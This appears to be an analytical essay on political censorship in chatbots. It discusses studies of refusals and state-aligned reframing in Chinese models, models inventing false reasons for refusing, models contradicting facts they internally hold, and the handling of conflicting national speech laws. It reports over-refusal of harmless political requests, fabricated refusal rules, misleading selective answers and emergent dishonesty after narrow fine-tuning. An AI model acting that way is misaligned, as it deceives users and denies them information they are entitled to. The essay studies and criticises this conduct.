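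Estimates of how much DeepSeek-R1 suppressed vary widely. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested it on 646 topics from an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. R1 returned an error or a blank for 12 topics, and for others it gave answers that dropped all of the topic's keywords. Together, these made up about 13% of the topics. R1 did neither for any of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

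*R1dacted* drew its subjects from the same archive but found that R1 suppressed most answers on every subject. R1 received 30 questions on each of 96 subjects and suppressed every answer on 66 of those subjects. The lowest suppression rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

The two studies used different definitions. *R1dacted* counted any stock answer that praised China without properly addressing the question. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification was certain. That reply contains the word "Taiwan", so a keyword test could count it as a relevant answer. The studies also covered different subjects, as the 646 topics included many less sensitive ones, such as the economy and rural life.

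*R1dacted* also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 suppressed and other companies' models did not treat as harmful. Only 2.7% of R1's responses to them were open refusals and the rest were stock answers, so counting only refusals would have missed more than 9,700 cases. Because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 suppressed, the collection doesn't show how often R1 restricts political questions in general. It is more useful for comparing languages. R1 suppressed 99.6% of the same prompts in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

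The evidence on models distilled from R1 also conflicts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found R1's restrictions in such models, but in *R1dacted* six of them suppressed answers to no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. *R1dacted* looked for refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed a subtler slant. R1 is now well out of date, and neither result shows what DeepSeek's current models do.

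### Fewer refusals, more official wording

Newer evidence suggests some Chinese models have replaced refusals with answers that favour the government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models politically sensitive pictures or asked about the same subjects in words, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English.

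An answer counted as reframed if it advanced the government's account against the documented record. One model described tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another answer called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models show the change most clearly:

| Model, oldest first | Refused | Reframed |
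|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Qwen became more open over this period if only refusals are counted. A search for typical refusal phrases across all nine models' answers found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers.

The cause of the change is uncertain. The newest models also differ in size or design from the oldest, and their answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for a slanted sentence. China's testing standard may also have encouraged the change, since it limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse but does not define a refusal, though nobody has tested that explanation. All nine models were small, so the companies' largest models may behave differently.

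Two AI models labelled all the answers, and three human experts checked a sample of 200. The experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals but much less on which were reframed. The models missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates of reframing are probably higher than those in the table.

Omissions were very weak evidence of censorship in this study. About 85% of all answers left out or misstated an expected fact, and the two non-Chinese models did slightly worse than the Chinese ones. Small models evidently miss many facts for reasons unrelated to censorship.

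### The study that found no difference between countries

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) reported that the seven models tested refused requests about China and Russia most often and requests about the United States and France least often. A model that often refused requests about one country usually refused often about the others too. The paper's conclusion that refusals "do not differ across countries" seems to contradict Liu and colleagues more than its results do.

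The study was also poorly suited to testing whether the country in a prompt affects refusals. For this comparison, the researchers had a model adapt a public collection of sensitive prompts about China for six countries, so the versions differed in more than the country's name. *R1dacted* examined what appears to be the same collection and found that an OpenAI model refused about 83% of the prompts, many of which were harmful. If most models would refuse a request anyway, changing the country can't affect the refusal rate much.

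Only two of the seven models, an older Qwen model and a version of Meta's Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a Chinese connection. Even a strong sensitivity to China in those two would be hard to see in an average of all seven. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it used nearly identical requests and reported the Chinese models separately.

### How much can the law explain?

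Chinese law requires providers to prevent broad categories of political content, and Chinese models restrict answers on many of the same subjects, so the law is a likely cause. But Chinese models also share training data and a home market, which could also explain the restrictions, and no study has varied the law while keeping everything else the same.

Training data probably isn't the main cause of the refusals. If it were, each model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese, but the gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

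The language of the prompt affects reframing more than refusal. Yang and colleagues found reframing in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. This fits with developers adding refusals in post-training while models pick up some official wording from their training text. Ahmed and colleagues also found American models picking up official wording this way.

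Pan and Xu's strongest argument that the law explains the gap between Chinese and American models is that the gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. A lack of skill or money should have affected those answers too. However, the researchers chose these questions partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them. Chinese training data probably also covers them better than the sensitive questions, so the comparison cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of earlier censorship.

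ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models based on a version released before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. That timing is consistent with the rules causing more refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain the difference equally well.

General caution explains part of the sensitivity to China, since American models, which don't have to follow Chinese law, showed a 23-point gap. If that caution affected Chinese models equally, about 39 points of their 62-point gap would remain unexplained. This rough calculation uses only four models in each group, but it suggests that something specific to Chinese developers has a large effect.

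Companies' own decisions matter too, because models under the same law behave very differently. In Pan and Xu's study, the three models released after the rules refused between 32% and 60% of the questions. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 about a month apart, yet V3 suppressed only 13% of the prompts that *R1dacted* had collected from R1. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) also found a division between Chinese models for international users and those for the domestic market.

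Companies can also restrict answers without such a law. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Google's Gemini, with its default filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

A small choice in training can have large and sometimes unintended effects. In another experiment, *R1dacted* added 30 suppressed answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. The resulting model suppressed its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and began to suppress answers on other sensitive subjects too. Some of the Chinese models' refusals of harmless criticism could have arisen this way, without a regulator or a manager asking for them.

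Chinese law is probably the main reason Chinese companies restrict political answers, but the companies' methods largely determine how broad the restrictions are. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as their post-training instructions or two versions of one model that differ only in the country they serve.

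## Does following a speech law make a chatbot dishonest?

A chatbot can obey a speech law without lying, because it can decline to answer and say why. It misleads people when it states something false, gives an invented reason for refusing, or presents a partial answer as a complete one. Researchers have found all three in chatbots built under strict content rules, and the Oversight Board found that American models also gave invented reasons for refusing.

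### What honesty requires

Honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false and not trying to create false beliefs in others. It does not require disclosing everything one knows. A doctor can decline to discuss another patient without being dishonest, but telling someone that the patient is well, while knowing otherwise, would be a lie.

This is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can be sure what a model believes. As a substitute, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, ask the model a neutral question and treat its answer as its belief. They count the model as dishonest if it contradicts that answer under pressure, for example when it is instructed to sell a harmful product. They also count it as deceptive if its written reasoning matches the belief but its final answer contradicts it.

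This test works badly on censored models, because a censored model may give the official account even when the question is neutral. The test would then record that account as the model's belief.

The people who build a chatbot do have beliefs, though. If they train it to say something they know is false, they are deceiving its users, whether or not the model has beliefs.

### Six answers to one question

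Imagine a kingdom that punishes insults to its king. The national auditor has accused the king of spending public money on a private estate, and a chatbot's model learned about the accusation in training. A user asks the chatbot whether anyone has accused the king of misusing public money.

| Type of answer | Example | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss accusations against the king here because of the royal insult law." | No |
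| Refusal without a reason | "I can't help with that." | No |
| Refusal with an invented reason | "I never discuss accusations against any head of state." | Yes, if the speaker knows this is untrue |
| Deflection | "The king has reigned since 1998 and supports many charities." | Usually not |
| Selective account | "The palace publishes its accounts every year, and auditors approved them in 2016." | Yes, if the aim is to suggest that nobody has accused the king |
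| False statement | "No, nobody has." | Yes |

The open refusal withholds the same fact as the false statement, but the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. The deflection is evasive, though most users will notice that it doesn't answer the question. The selective account is harder to detect because it looks like an answer. Every word may be true, yet the user will probably conclude that the king's finances are in order.

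Real answers can be harder to classify. The Chinese model told Pan and Xu that there was no official information identifying Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. That may have been literally correct, since the Chinese government has little reason to call him one, but it wrongly suggests that his well-documented activism is in doubt.

### When silence misleads

There is a good case for judging silence more harshly than in the table. People who ask a chatbot a question expect the answer to include the most important facts. If it leaves one out without saying so, they will reasonably assume that the fact does not exist. A refusal without an explanation can also mislead, because the user may think that the request was harmful or that nobody knows the answer.

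Some refusals encourage that second mistake. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports that some of the replies it counted as refusals said the model did not know the politician. Such a reply is honest if the model lacks the information, but if the model has it, the reply is a false statement that looks like modesty.

But not every omission can count as deception, because every answer leaves out most of what the model could say. A fairer test is whether the missing fact would change the answer to the user's question, and whether the user has any sign that it is missing. The auditor's accusation clearly would change the answer, but the cost of the king's coronation would not, so leaving out the cost misleads nobody.

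### Reasons that models invent

In the Oversight Board's test, several models justified a refusal with a general rule they did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticizing Turkey's president, and in one reply it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote every flyer requested about Donald Trump and King Charles III.

Gemini 3 Pro was inconsistent even about a single leader. It refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it did not produce protest flyers or content attacking world leaders, but it wrote two of the five flyers requested about him. Of the ten models, only Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never claimed to be unable to write about particular leaders.

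Chinese models also give doubtful reasons for refusing to answer. *R1dacted* reproduces an example in which DeepSeek-R1, asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, replied that it could not answer because it was designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". This implies that answering a history question would be harmful. Pan and Xu quote a refusal in which ChatGLM said that it could "only provide objective information", as if the question had no factual answer.

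A chatbot can also cite a law that isn't the actual cause of its refusal. Gemini 3 Pro told the Board's researchers that it was "unable" to criticize the king of Thailand or violate lèse-majesté laws. But it wrote one of the five flyers they requested about the king, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote all five.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A model generates an explanation for a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and it normally can't look up why its developers trained it to refuse. After declining to criticize a leader, it may claim to have a general rule against criticizing leaders because that is a plausible explanation, whether or not the rule exists.

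Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Before refusing, the model would write a detailed plan for the task, sometimes including pieces of code, so someone reading the plan would have expected it to help. The final answer was just a stock apology. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the model without DeepSeek's external filters, so the refusal must have come from the model itself.

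A chatbot's stated reason for refusing can still give researchers a hypothesis to test. Gemini's frequent references to lèse-majesté suggest that it associates criticism of the Thai king with the law against it. To find out whether that association caused the refusals, researchers would have to change the association and see whether the refusals stopped.

### Is an unintended false reason dishonest?

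If a model has nothing resembling a belief about its own rules, a false explanation is a mistake rather than a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes. So a trained falsehood may be closer to a reflex than to a plan to deceive.

This defence works better for the model than for the company. If a company's helpline staff kept making up policies, customers would expect the company to correct them, even if the staff meant no harm. AI companies have known since at least July 2026, when the Board published its findings, that their models do something similar. A company that knows this and doesn't correct it is at least careless about the truth.

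The user is misled either way. Someone who reads that a chatbot never criticizes any leader will think it treats all leaders equally, which the Board found untrue. A bare "I can't help with that" would have been more honest, although it explains less.

### Do censored models know the facts they deny?

A chatbot that says something false about Tiananmen Square may be repeating the only account it has learned. To call the answer a lie, researchers need evidence that the chatbot has also learned a more accurate one.

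The main study on this question is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026). It tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as Falun Gong, the 1989 protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. It compared their answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an OpenAI model's answers and checked by a Google model. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, the larger Qwen model usually said that the government had always protected them, but it occasionally answered the same kind of question correctly.

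Three other findings suggest that the models knew more than they said:

- The researchers altered the smaller model without teaching it anything about the censored subjects. The share of the facts that it gave correctly over ten attempts rose from 26% to 73%, so most of the additional facts must already have been in the model.
- When a Qwen model judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did.
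- Simple classifiers could often tell false answers from true ones by reading the models' internal activity, even though the researchers had trained these classifiers on unrelated subjects.

The smaller model was much worse at admitting its errors. When the researchers asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A user who asks a chatbot whether it just lied may therefore learn very little.

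The study doesn't show how often Qwen models say false things about China, because the researchers kept only those of their 960 initial questions that the larger model answered least accurately, preferring questions that drew both true and false answers. Three much larger Chinese models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, also scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions, but another set would have given different scores.

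A model that gives false answers may not be concealing what it believes. A model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign reporting has learned two conflicting accounts, and the wording of a request may determine which one it repeats. The model's ability to recognise its own false answers counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because asking it to check facts could itself bring out the foreign account.

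There is good evidence that these models often contradict accurate information they contain, but much weaker evidence that they intend to deceive. These contradictions are stronger evidence of falsehood than the earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned topics its answers left out, because leaving a topic out is not the same as denying it.

### Side effects on questions about other countries

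Restrictions meant for one country's politics can distort answers about another country's. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights.

When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its English answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally. A country's friendliness to China made no obvious difference.

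On the ten topics with the most inserted Chinese messaging, the four models' average rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was the exception, at about 14% in both languages.

Most of these answers are deflections rather than lies. A user who asks about Australia and reads about China can see that something has gone wrong. An answer that attributes China's position to the country the user asked about is more dangerous, because the user may not know that the attribution is wrong.

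CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used an AI model to score the answers. It also reached the models through a service that passes requests to different hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The results show what users of that service could have received in April 2026. The inserted phrases were recognisably official slogans, but the results don't show that China's rules caused these answers.

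### Side effects on computer code

A political effect on code security would be a more surprising side effect, because writing secure code has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a short description of who the code was for. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the code written without any description and in 27.2% of the code written for an industrial control system in Tibet.

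CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the two figures imply an increase of about 43%, or eight percentage points. It also reports that mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurts made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no rates for them. CrowdStrike used an AI judge to identify flawed code, and the judge was right 91% of the time on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

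The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so the difference is about 20 more flawed programs. It also tested 121 combinations, including the one without a description. If the descriptions had no effect and the answers were independent, a rise this large would still be expected in one or two combinations by chance.

An attempt to repeat the finding failed. The forum post by gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four kinds of test:

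| Test | Result with politically sensitive descriptions |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, five answers each, with an AI judge scoring security | No noticeable difference |
| Simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws | No noticeable difference |
| General programming problems | Solved normally; refusals began only with a reference to a "Falun Gong terrorist group" |
| 282 samples from a standard security test, checked by fixed rules instead of an AI judge | No noticeable difference |

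This doesn't settle the matter either. The first test had only 100 answers for each description, so it would miss the difference about 70% of the time even if CrowdStrike's figures were exactly right. In one of the tests with an AI judge, about 85% of the code counted as flawed even without a political description, which left little room for the rate to rise. gersonkroiz also notes that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

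The claim that political words make DeepSeek's code less secure is still unconfirmed. CrowdStrike itself says it does not know the cause and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and then responded badly when they appeared in a prompt.

Even if the effect is real, flawed code is not a lie, though a false assurance about the code comes closer to one. In one example, R1 wrote insecure code for a financial institution in Tibet and insisted that it followed "PayPal's best practices". Models also make such claims about ordinary code, so one example does not show that the reference to Tibet caused the false claim.

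### Does concealment in one area spread to others?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training a model to conceal political facts makes it less truthful about unrelated subjects. The closest evidence comes from "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

Hu and colleagues trained copies of a small Meta model on either correct or incorrect answers in one field, then tested their honesty on other matters. On one test, the model scored 34.3 out of 100 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Wrong medical answers lowered the score on the same test from 55.1 to 38.0. In another experiment, when 1% of the training examples were bad medical advice, the honesty score fell by 25% for a small Qwen model and by 8% for the Meta model. The pattern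 had exceptions, including a test on which wrong mathematics did not lower the score.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) similarly predicts that training a model to deny having preferences, whether or not the denial is accurate, will make its statements about itself less reliable in general. The paper doesn't test political censorship, so its prediction applies here only by analogy.

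The analogy is strongest for models trained to give false answers, since wrong medical advice and a false account of a protest both teach a model to say untrue things. It is much weaker for models trained to refuse openly, because a refusal can be entirely truthful. Censorship training also concerns recognisable subjects, so a model might learn a narrow rule about those subjects and stay truthful elsewhere. *R1dacted* found in an experiment that suppression of answers about Taiwan spread to other sensitive subjects, but those subjects are much more closely related to Taiwan than medicine or mathematics is.

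Any spread of dishonesty might also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. A commercial model is trained on far more ordinary examples than that, which could hide or remove a side effect.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse questions about a ruler and name the law that requires the refusal, a second to answer the same questions falsely, and a third on the same number of ordinary examples. They could then ask all three about unrelated subjects. If only the second copy became less truthful, providers would have another good reason to prefer open refusals.

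### What a notice preserves

The usual proposal is to tell users when a law has affected an answer. OpenAI has promised such notices in ChatGPT, and the Oversight Board wants companies to identify the country and the restriction as well.

A notice helps most when the chatbot gives a selective account. If the chatbot adds that it has left out accusations against the king because of the royal insult law, the user no longer has reason to think that the answer is complete. The notice also tells people that the law has kept information from them, so they can search elsewhere, complain to the provider or campaign against the law.

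A chatbot's honesty does not restore the information it withholds. A user in a country that also blocks foreign news sites may have nowhere else to find it. To that user, an honest chatbot that withholds the auditor's report is only slightly more useful than one that says nothing.

A legal notice can also reveal the answer it replaces. Suppose a user asks, for each of ten ministers, whether anyone has accused them of corruption. The chatbot answers "no" for nine and displays the notice for the tenth. The user can now guess that someone has accused the tenth, and officials may say that the notice is itself an insult. A provider can avoid this by showing the notice for every question about accusations against ministers, but it would then also withhold nine harmless answers.

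Another objection is that a notice can give false reassurance. If users learn to expect one whenever something is missing, they may put too much trust in answers without one. A notice attached to a filter would not reveal gaps in the training data or a slant learned from state media, so it should make clear that other information may also be missing. It should also come from the provider's records, since a model may invent a law just as it invents company rules.

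### When the law forbids the notice

A government could also prohibit the notice, for example by treating the existence of a restriction as secret. In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI does not explain what it would do in that case.

Such a rule would still not force a chatbot to lie. The chatbot could refuse to discuss the whole subject without giving a reason, which is less informative but honest. The provider could also publish a general warning, outside the country if necessary, that local law limits some of the chatbot's answers there. But the chatbot would be dishonest if it removed the accusations, kept the praise and presented the result as a full account of the king's reign.

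The pressure to do that is greatest when the rules discourage refusals as well as forbidden content, as China's testing standard does. A provider that is unsure about a question could reduce the problem by saying its answer is incomplete, unless the authorities object to that too.

A law that requires a particular statement differs from one that only prohibits speech. If the kingdom ordered chatbots to say that nobody had ever accused the king, a provider that knew about the auditor's report could stay honest only by breaking the law or no longer offering the chatbot there.

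## Can a chatbot be neutral while following each country's law?

A chatbot that follows each country's speech laws cannot be neutral in every sense, because those laws protect some rulers, religions and versions of history but not others. If it applies every country's law equally, it often cannot treat their rulers equally. Providers therefore have to decide which kind of neutrality to promise and what to do when a law rules it out. Since 2025 the United States has made this harder by warning companies that applying foreign speech rules to Americans may break consumer protection law.

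### Three meanings of neutrality

People who want a neutral chatbot may want any of these things:

- **One standard for all governments.** The chatbot will write a critical flyer about any leader, or about none. The Oversight Board tested models for this kind of neutrality.
- **Equal treatment of the sides within a country.** Supporters and opponents of a government get the same help, and factual answers include both sides' case. OpenAI's promise not to let localization change the balance of facts belongs here.
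- **Equal deference to every country's law.** The provider obeys Thai law in Thailand and British law in Britain, without judging either.

Suppose a user in London and a user in Bangkok each ask for a limerick mocking their own king. British law permits this, but Thailand's lèse-majesté law forbids it. A chatbot that obeys both laws will mock Charles III and decline to mock Vajiralongkorn. Its provider then treats the two kings differently, even though it defers equally to both legal systems. It also favours one side within Thailand, because a royalist there can still get a poem praising the king.

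Other rules cause different problems:

| Rule | One standard for both kings? | Same help for both sides? | Obeys both countries' laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the law where the user is | No | Not in Thailand | Yes |
| Write the limerick for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never mock a monarch | Yes | No, because the chatbot still writes praise | Yes |
| Never write verse about a monarch | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes |

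A ban on all verse about monarchs passes every test, but only because the chatbot refuses to write a limerick for either user. Even this ban is less balanced than it looks, because the palace has many other ways to publish praise, while a critic in Bangkok has few safe ways to publish mockery.

Equal deference to each country's law has the weakest claim to neutrality, because it makes a provider neutral between governments, including those that jail their opponents, rather than between the chatbot's users. For factual questions about politics, balance between the sides usually matters most, because an answer that omits one side's case can mislead a user who never compares answers from different countries.

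### When national laws conflict

Two speech laws truly conflict only when one requires what the other forbids, and most differences between speech laws are not of this kind. British law permits satire of Charles III but doesn't require it, so a company that refuses to mock any king obeys both British law and the law of a country that bans mocking its king. India and Pakistan, however, each prohibit maps that depart from their own official borders in Kashmir, so no single map is lawful in both. A company can still obey both laws by showing each country a different map.

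That solution works only while each country limits its demands to its own territory. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. A federal judge in California ruled the next year that American courts could not enforce the order without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling the question. In 2019, in a case brought by the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the European Union's highest court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide.

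A worldwide order against a chatbot could affect many more people than an order against one post. If a Thai court ordered a provider to stop its model from insulting the king anywhere, and the provider complied, users in Britain and the United States would lose access to a whole type of lawful satire from the model. Complying could also expose the provider to a claim under American law for censoring its customers on behalf of a foreign state.

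### Four ways to respond to a restrictive law

One option is for a chatbot to follow the law of each country. Xi Jinping argued in 2015 that each country has the right to choose how it regulates the internet. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, took a similar view in 2022, writing that by free speech "I simply mean that which matches the law". The best argument for this position is that German voters can replace the legislators who keep the law against Holocaust denial, but they did not elect the managers of an American AI company.

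The argument for following each country's law is much weaker where voters can't change the law. In 2023 Thai voters gave the most seats to a party that had promised to amend the lèse-majesté law, and the next year the Constitutional Court dissolved the party for campaigning to change it. Musk's companies also haven't followed that principle consistently, since X left Grok's account visible after Turkey ordered it blocked.

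**Following the law narrowly and visibly** is roughly OpenAI's position for ChatGPT, and the company promises to identify each legal omission. A narrow restriction removes fewer answers than a broad one, and with a notice, users know that something is missing. OpenAI also argues that few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves, so most need to adapt an existing one. The main objection is that notifying users doesn't make an unjust law any fairer, and the provider is still enforcing it.

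**Companies could refuse orders that violate international human rights law.** The Turkish rights groups that criticized X for hiding accounts want platforms to stop taking part in state censorship. The Oversight Board comes close to this position. It wants AI companies to publish policies on demands that conflict with human rights law, but it also describes blocking content in a single country as a less restrictive way to comply. This approach lets a company rely on an external standard instead of its own political preferences or the government's. Refusal can also succeed, as X's defiance over Grok's account suggests.

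A company can withdraw from the market, as Google did with its mainland Chinese search service in 2010. Local staff and assets give the government something to threaten, and the government can demand more once the company has invested. Leaving removes much of that leverage, and the company doesn't have to build a censored product.

A provider doesn't have to treat every country's law the same way. It could follow Germany's law against Holocaust denial, apply Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy as narrowly as possible, and not offer its chatbot in China.

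### Three test cases

These positions can be applied to three examples: a limerick insulting the Thai king, an essay denying the Holocaust and a sketch mocking a prophet. The sketch would break a hypothetical blasphemy law that an elected parliament passed and 80% of the public supports.

| Position | Thai king | Holocaust denial in Germany | Popular blasphemy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow local law | Refuse in Thailand | Refuse in Germany | Refuse in that country |
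| Follow it narrowly and visibly | Refuse the insult in Thailand and name the law, but answer questions about the monarchy | Refuse the essay in Germany, but explain the history and why deniers are wrong | Refuse the sketch there, but discuss arguments against the religion |
| Refuse orders that violate human rights | Write the limerick | Probably refuse the essay, because the law is defensible | Write the sketch unless it incites hatred |
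| Withdraw | Leave if Thailand insists on broad censorship | Stay | Leave if the law also forbids serious discussion |

The problem with refusing on principle to follow the law in the Thai case is that the user bears most of the risk. If a California company lets its chatbot write the limerick, the chatbot may be blocked, but the user in Bangkok could go to prison. The company could warn the user about the law first and let them decide, though that would not protect any staff it has in Thailand.

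Following the Thai law narrowly is difficult because the provider can't know in advance what a court would consider an insult. Even a sober answer about royal spending might count as one, so a cautious company would probably block more than the law requires.

The positions differ little on the German case. A law against genocide denial can meet the human rights test if it targets hatred, and a provider that left Germany would deprive millions of people of a useful product over a very small category of text. The positions differ more outside Germany. A provider may still refuse to write Holocaust denial for someone in Texas, but it should base the refusal on its own policy, because German law doesn't apply there.

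The blasphemy law is the hardest case because the public chose it. Supporters of following local law can argue that a foreign company shouldn't overrule an elected parliament and most voters. Opponents can reply that freedom of expression mainly protects people with unpopular views, so a large majority can't settle the matter. The 80% figure may also be unreliable, since people who oppose a blasphemy law have good reason not to tell a pollster.

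The narrow approach is the best compromise for this law, as long as users can still read the case against the religion. They would lose the sketch but not the information they need to make up their own minds. The approach works much less well under a law as vague as China's ban on harming "the nation's image", because a provider can't apply a ban narrowly without knowing what it covers.

### Are international standards neutral?

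A provider that relies on human rights law has to decide whose interpretation to use. The UN Human Rights Committee regards blasphemy laws as incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights unless they target incitement. But in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a €480 fine that an Austrian court had imposed on a woman for implying at a seminar that the Prophet Muhammad was a paedophile. The two bodies could therefore disagree about the same chatbot answer.

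Governments disagree about which speech international law should prohibit. Between 1999 and 2010, UN bodies repeatedly passed resolutions against the "defamation of religions", sponsored mainly by Muslim-majority states. The sponsors dropped the idea in 2011 as support declined. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Saudi Arabia has never joined the treaty. The United States has, but it rejected any obligation under Article 20 that would restrict speech its constitution protects.

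These disagreements weaken the claim that international standards are politically neutral. They matter less in extreme cases, since both the Committee and the European Court would be very unlikely to defend Thailand's 30-year sentence for ten social media posts. A provider could reasonably use human rights law to reject the worst orders while accepting that the law is unclear on some others.

### Google's departure from China

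Google tried to keep its filtering in China narrow and visible before it withdrew. In 2006 it launched google.cn, a search engine that removed results the Chinese authorities objected to and told users when it had done so. Google accepted that filtering conflicted with its mission but argued that offering Chinese users no proper service would conflict with it more.

In January 2010 Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers in China had attacked the company and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He said Google was no longer willing to censor google.cn, even if this meant closing it. In March, Google began sending google.cn visitors to an uncensored search engine in Hong Kong.

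Users in mainland China gained little from the change because the government's own filters blocked many sensitive searches. Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from more than a third in late 2009 to about a fifth a year later, according to the research firm Analysys International. Baidu, which censored its results, gained most of what Google lost. Google later worked on another censored search service for China, called Dragonfly, but told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

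This history supports the usual argument against withdrawal, which is that users end up with a more censored local product. For chatbots, though, users might gain much less from an American company staying than refusal rates in tests suggest. American models refused far fewer questions about Chinese politics than Chinese models did in Pan and Xu's tests, but the American models had not been adapted to meet China's rules. An American chatbot approved by the regulator would have to restrict many of the same subjects.

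The argument against withdrawing is more convincing in Thailand, where a provider could refuse to write insults to the king and still answer most questions about politics, medicine and work. Withdrawing would deprive users of those answers in protest at a restriction on a few others.

### A method for handling government orders

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008, along with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its guidelines set out how a technology company should handle government demands that restrict expression. The Oversight Board cites them as an example of work that AI companies could build on.

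Suppose an official in Bangkok telephones a provider and asks it to stop its chatbot from discussing royal spending. Under the GNI's approach, the company would take these steps:

1. Ask for the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official.
2. Check that the government has followed its own legal procedures.
3. Interpret the demand narrowly, both in what it covers and in where it applies.
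4. Ask the government to clarify or change the demand if it is too broad, and consider challenging it in court.
5. Tell users about the restriction unless the law prohibits this.

The request might end at the first step, because an official who wants to avoid publicity may not put it in writing. If the official does send a written order, the company might narrow it from "royal spending" to particular insulting statements and apply it only to users in Thailand.

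Under the guidelines, a company combines the narrow approach with a willingness to resist. It doesn't have to challenge every bad order, and it can consider the cost and its chances of success. This makes the guidelines practical, but it also means two companies could follow them carefully and reach opposite decisions.

The steps would also not cover a restriction that a chatbot picked up from its training data, because they begin with a government demand.

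### The American warning about foreign censorship

Ridgway, Simon and colleagues report in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) that Andrew Ferguson wrote to technology companies on 21 August 2025 about their compliance with foreign laws. Ferguson chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The 14 companies the FTC named included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

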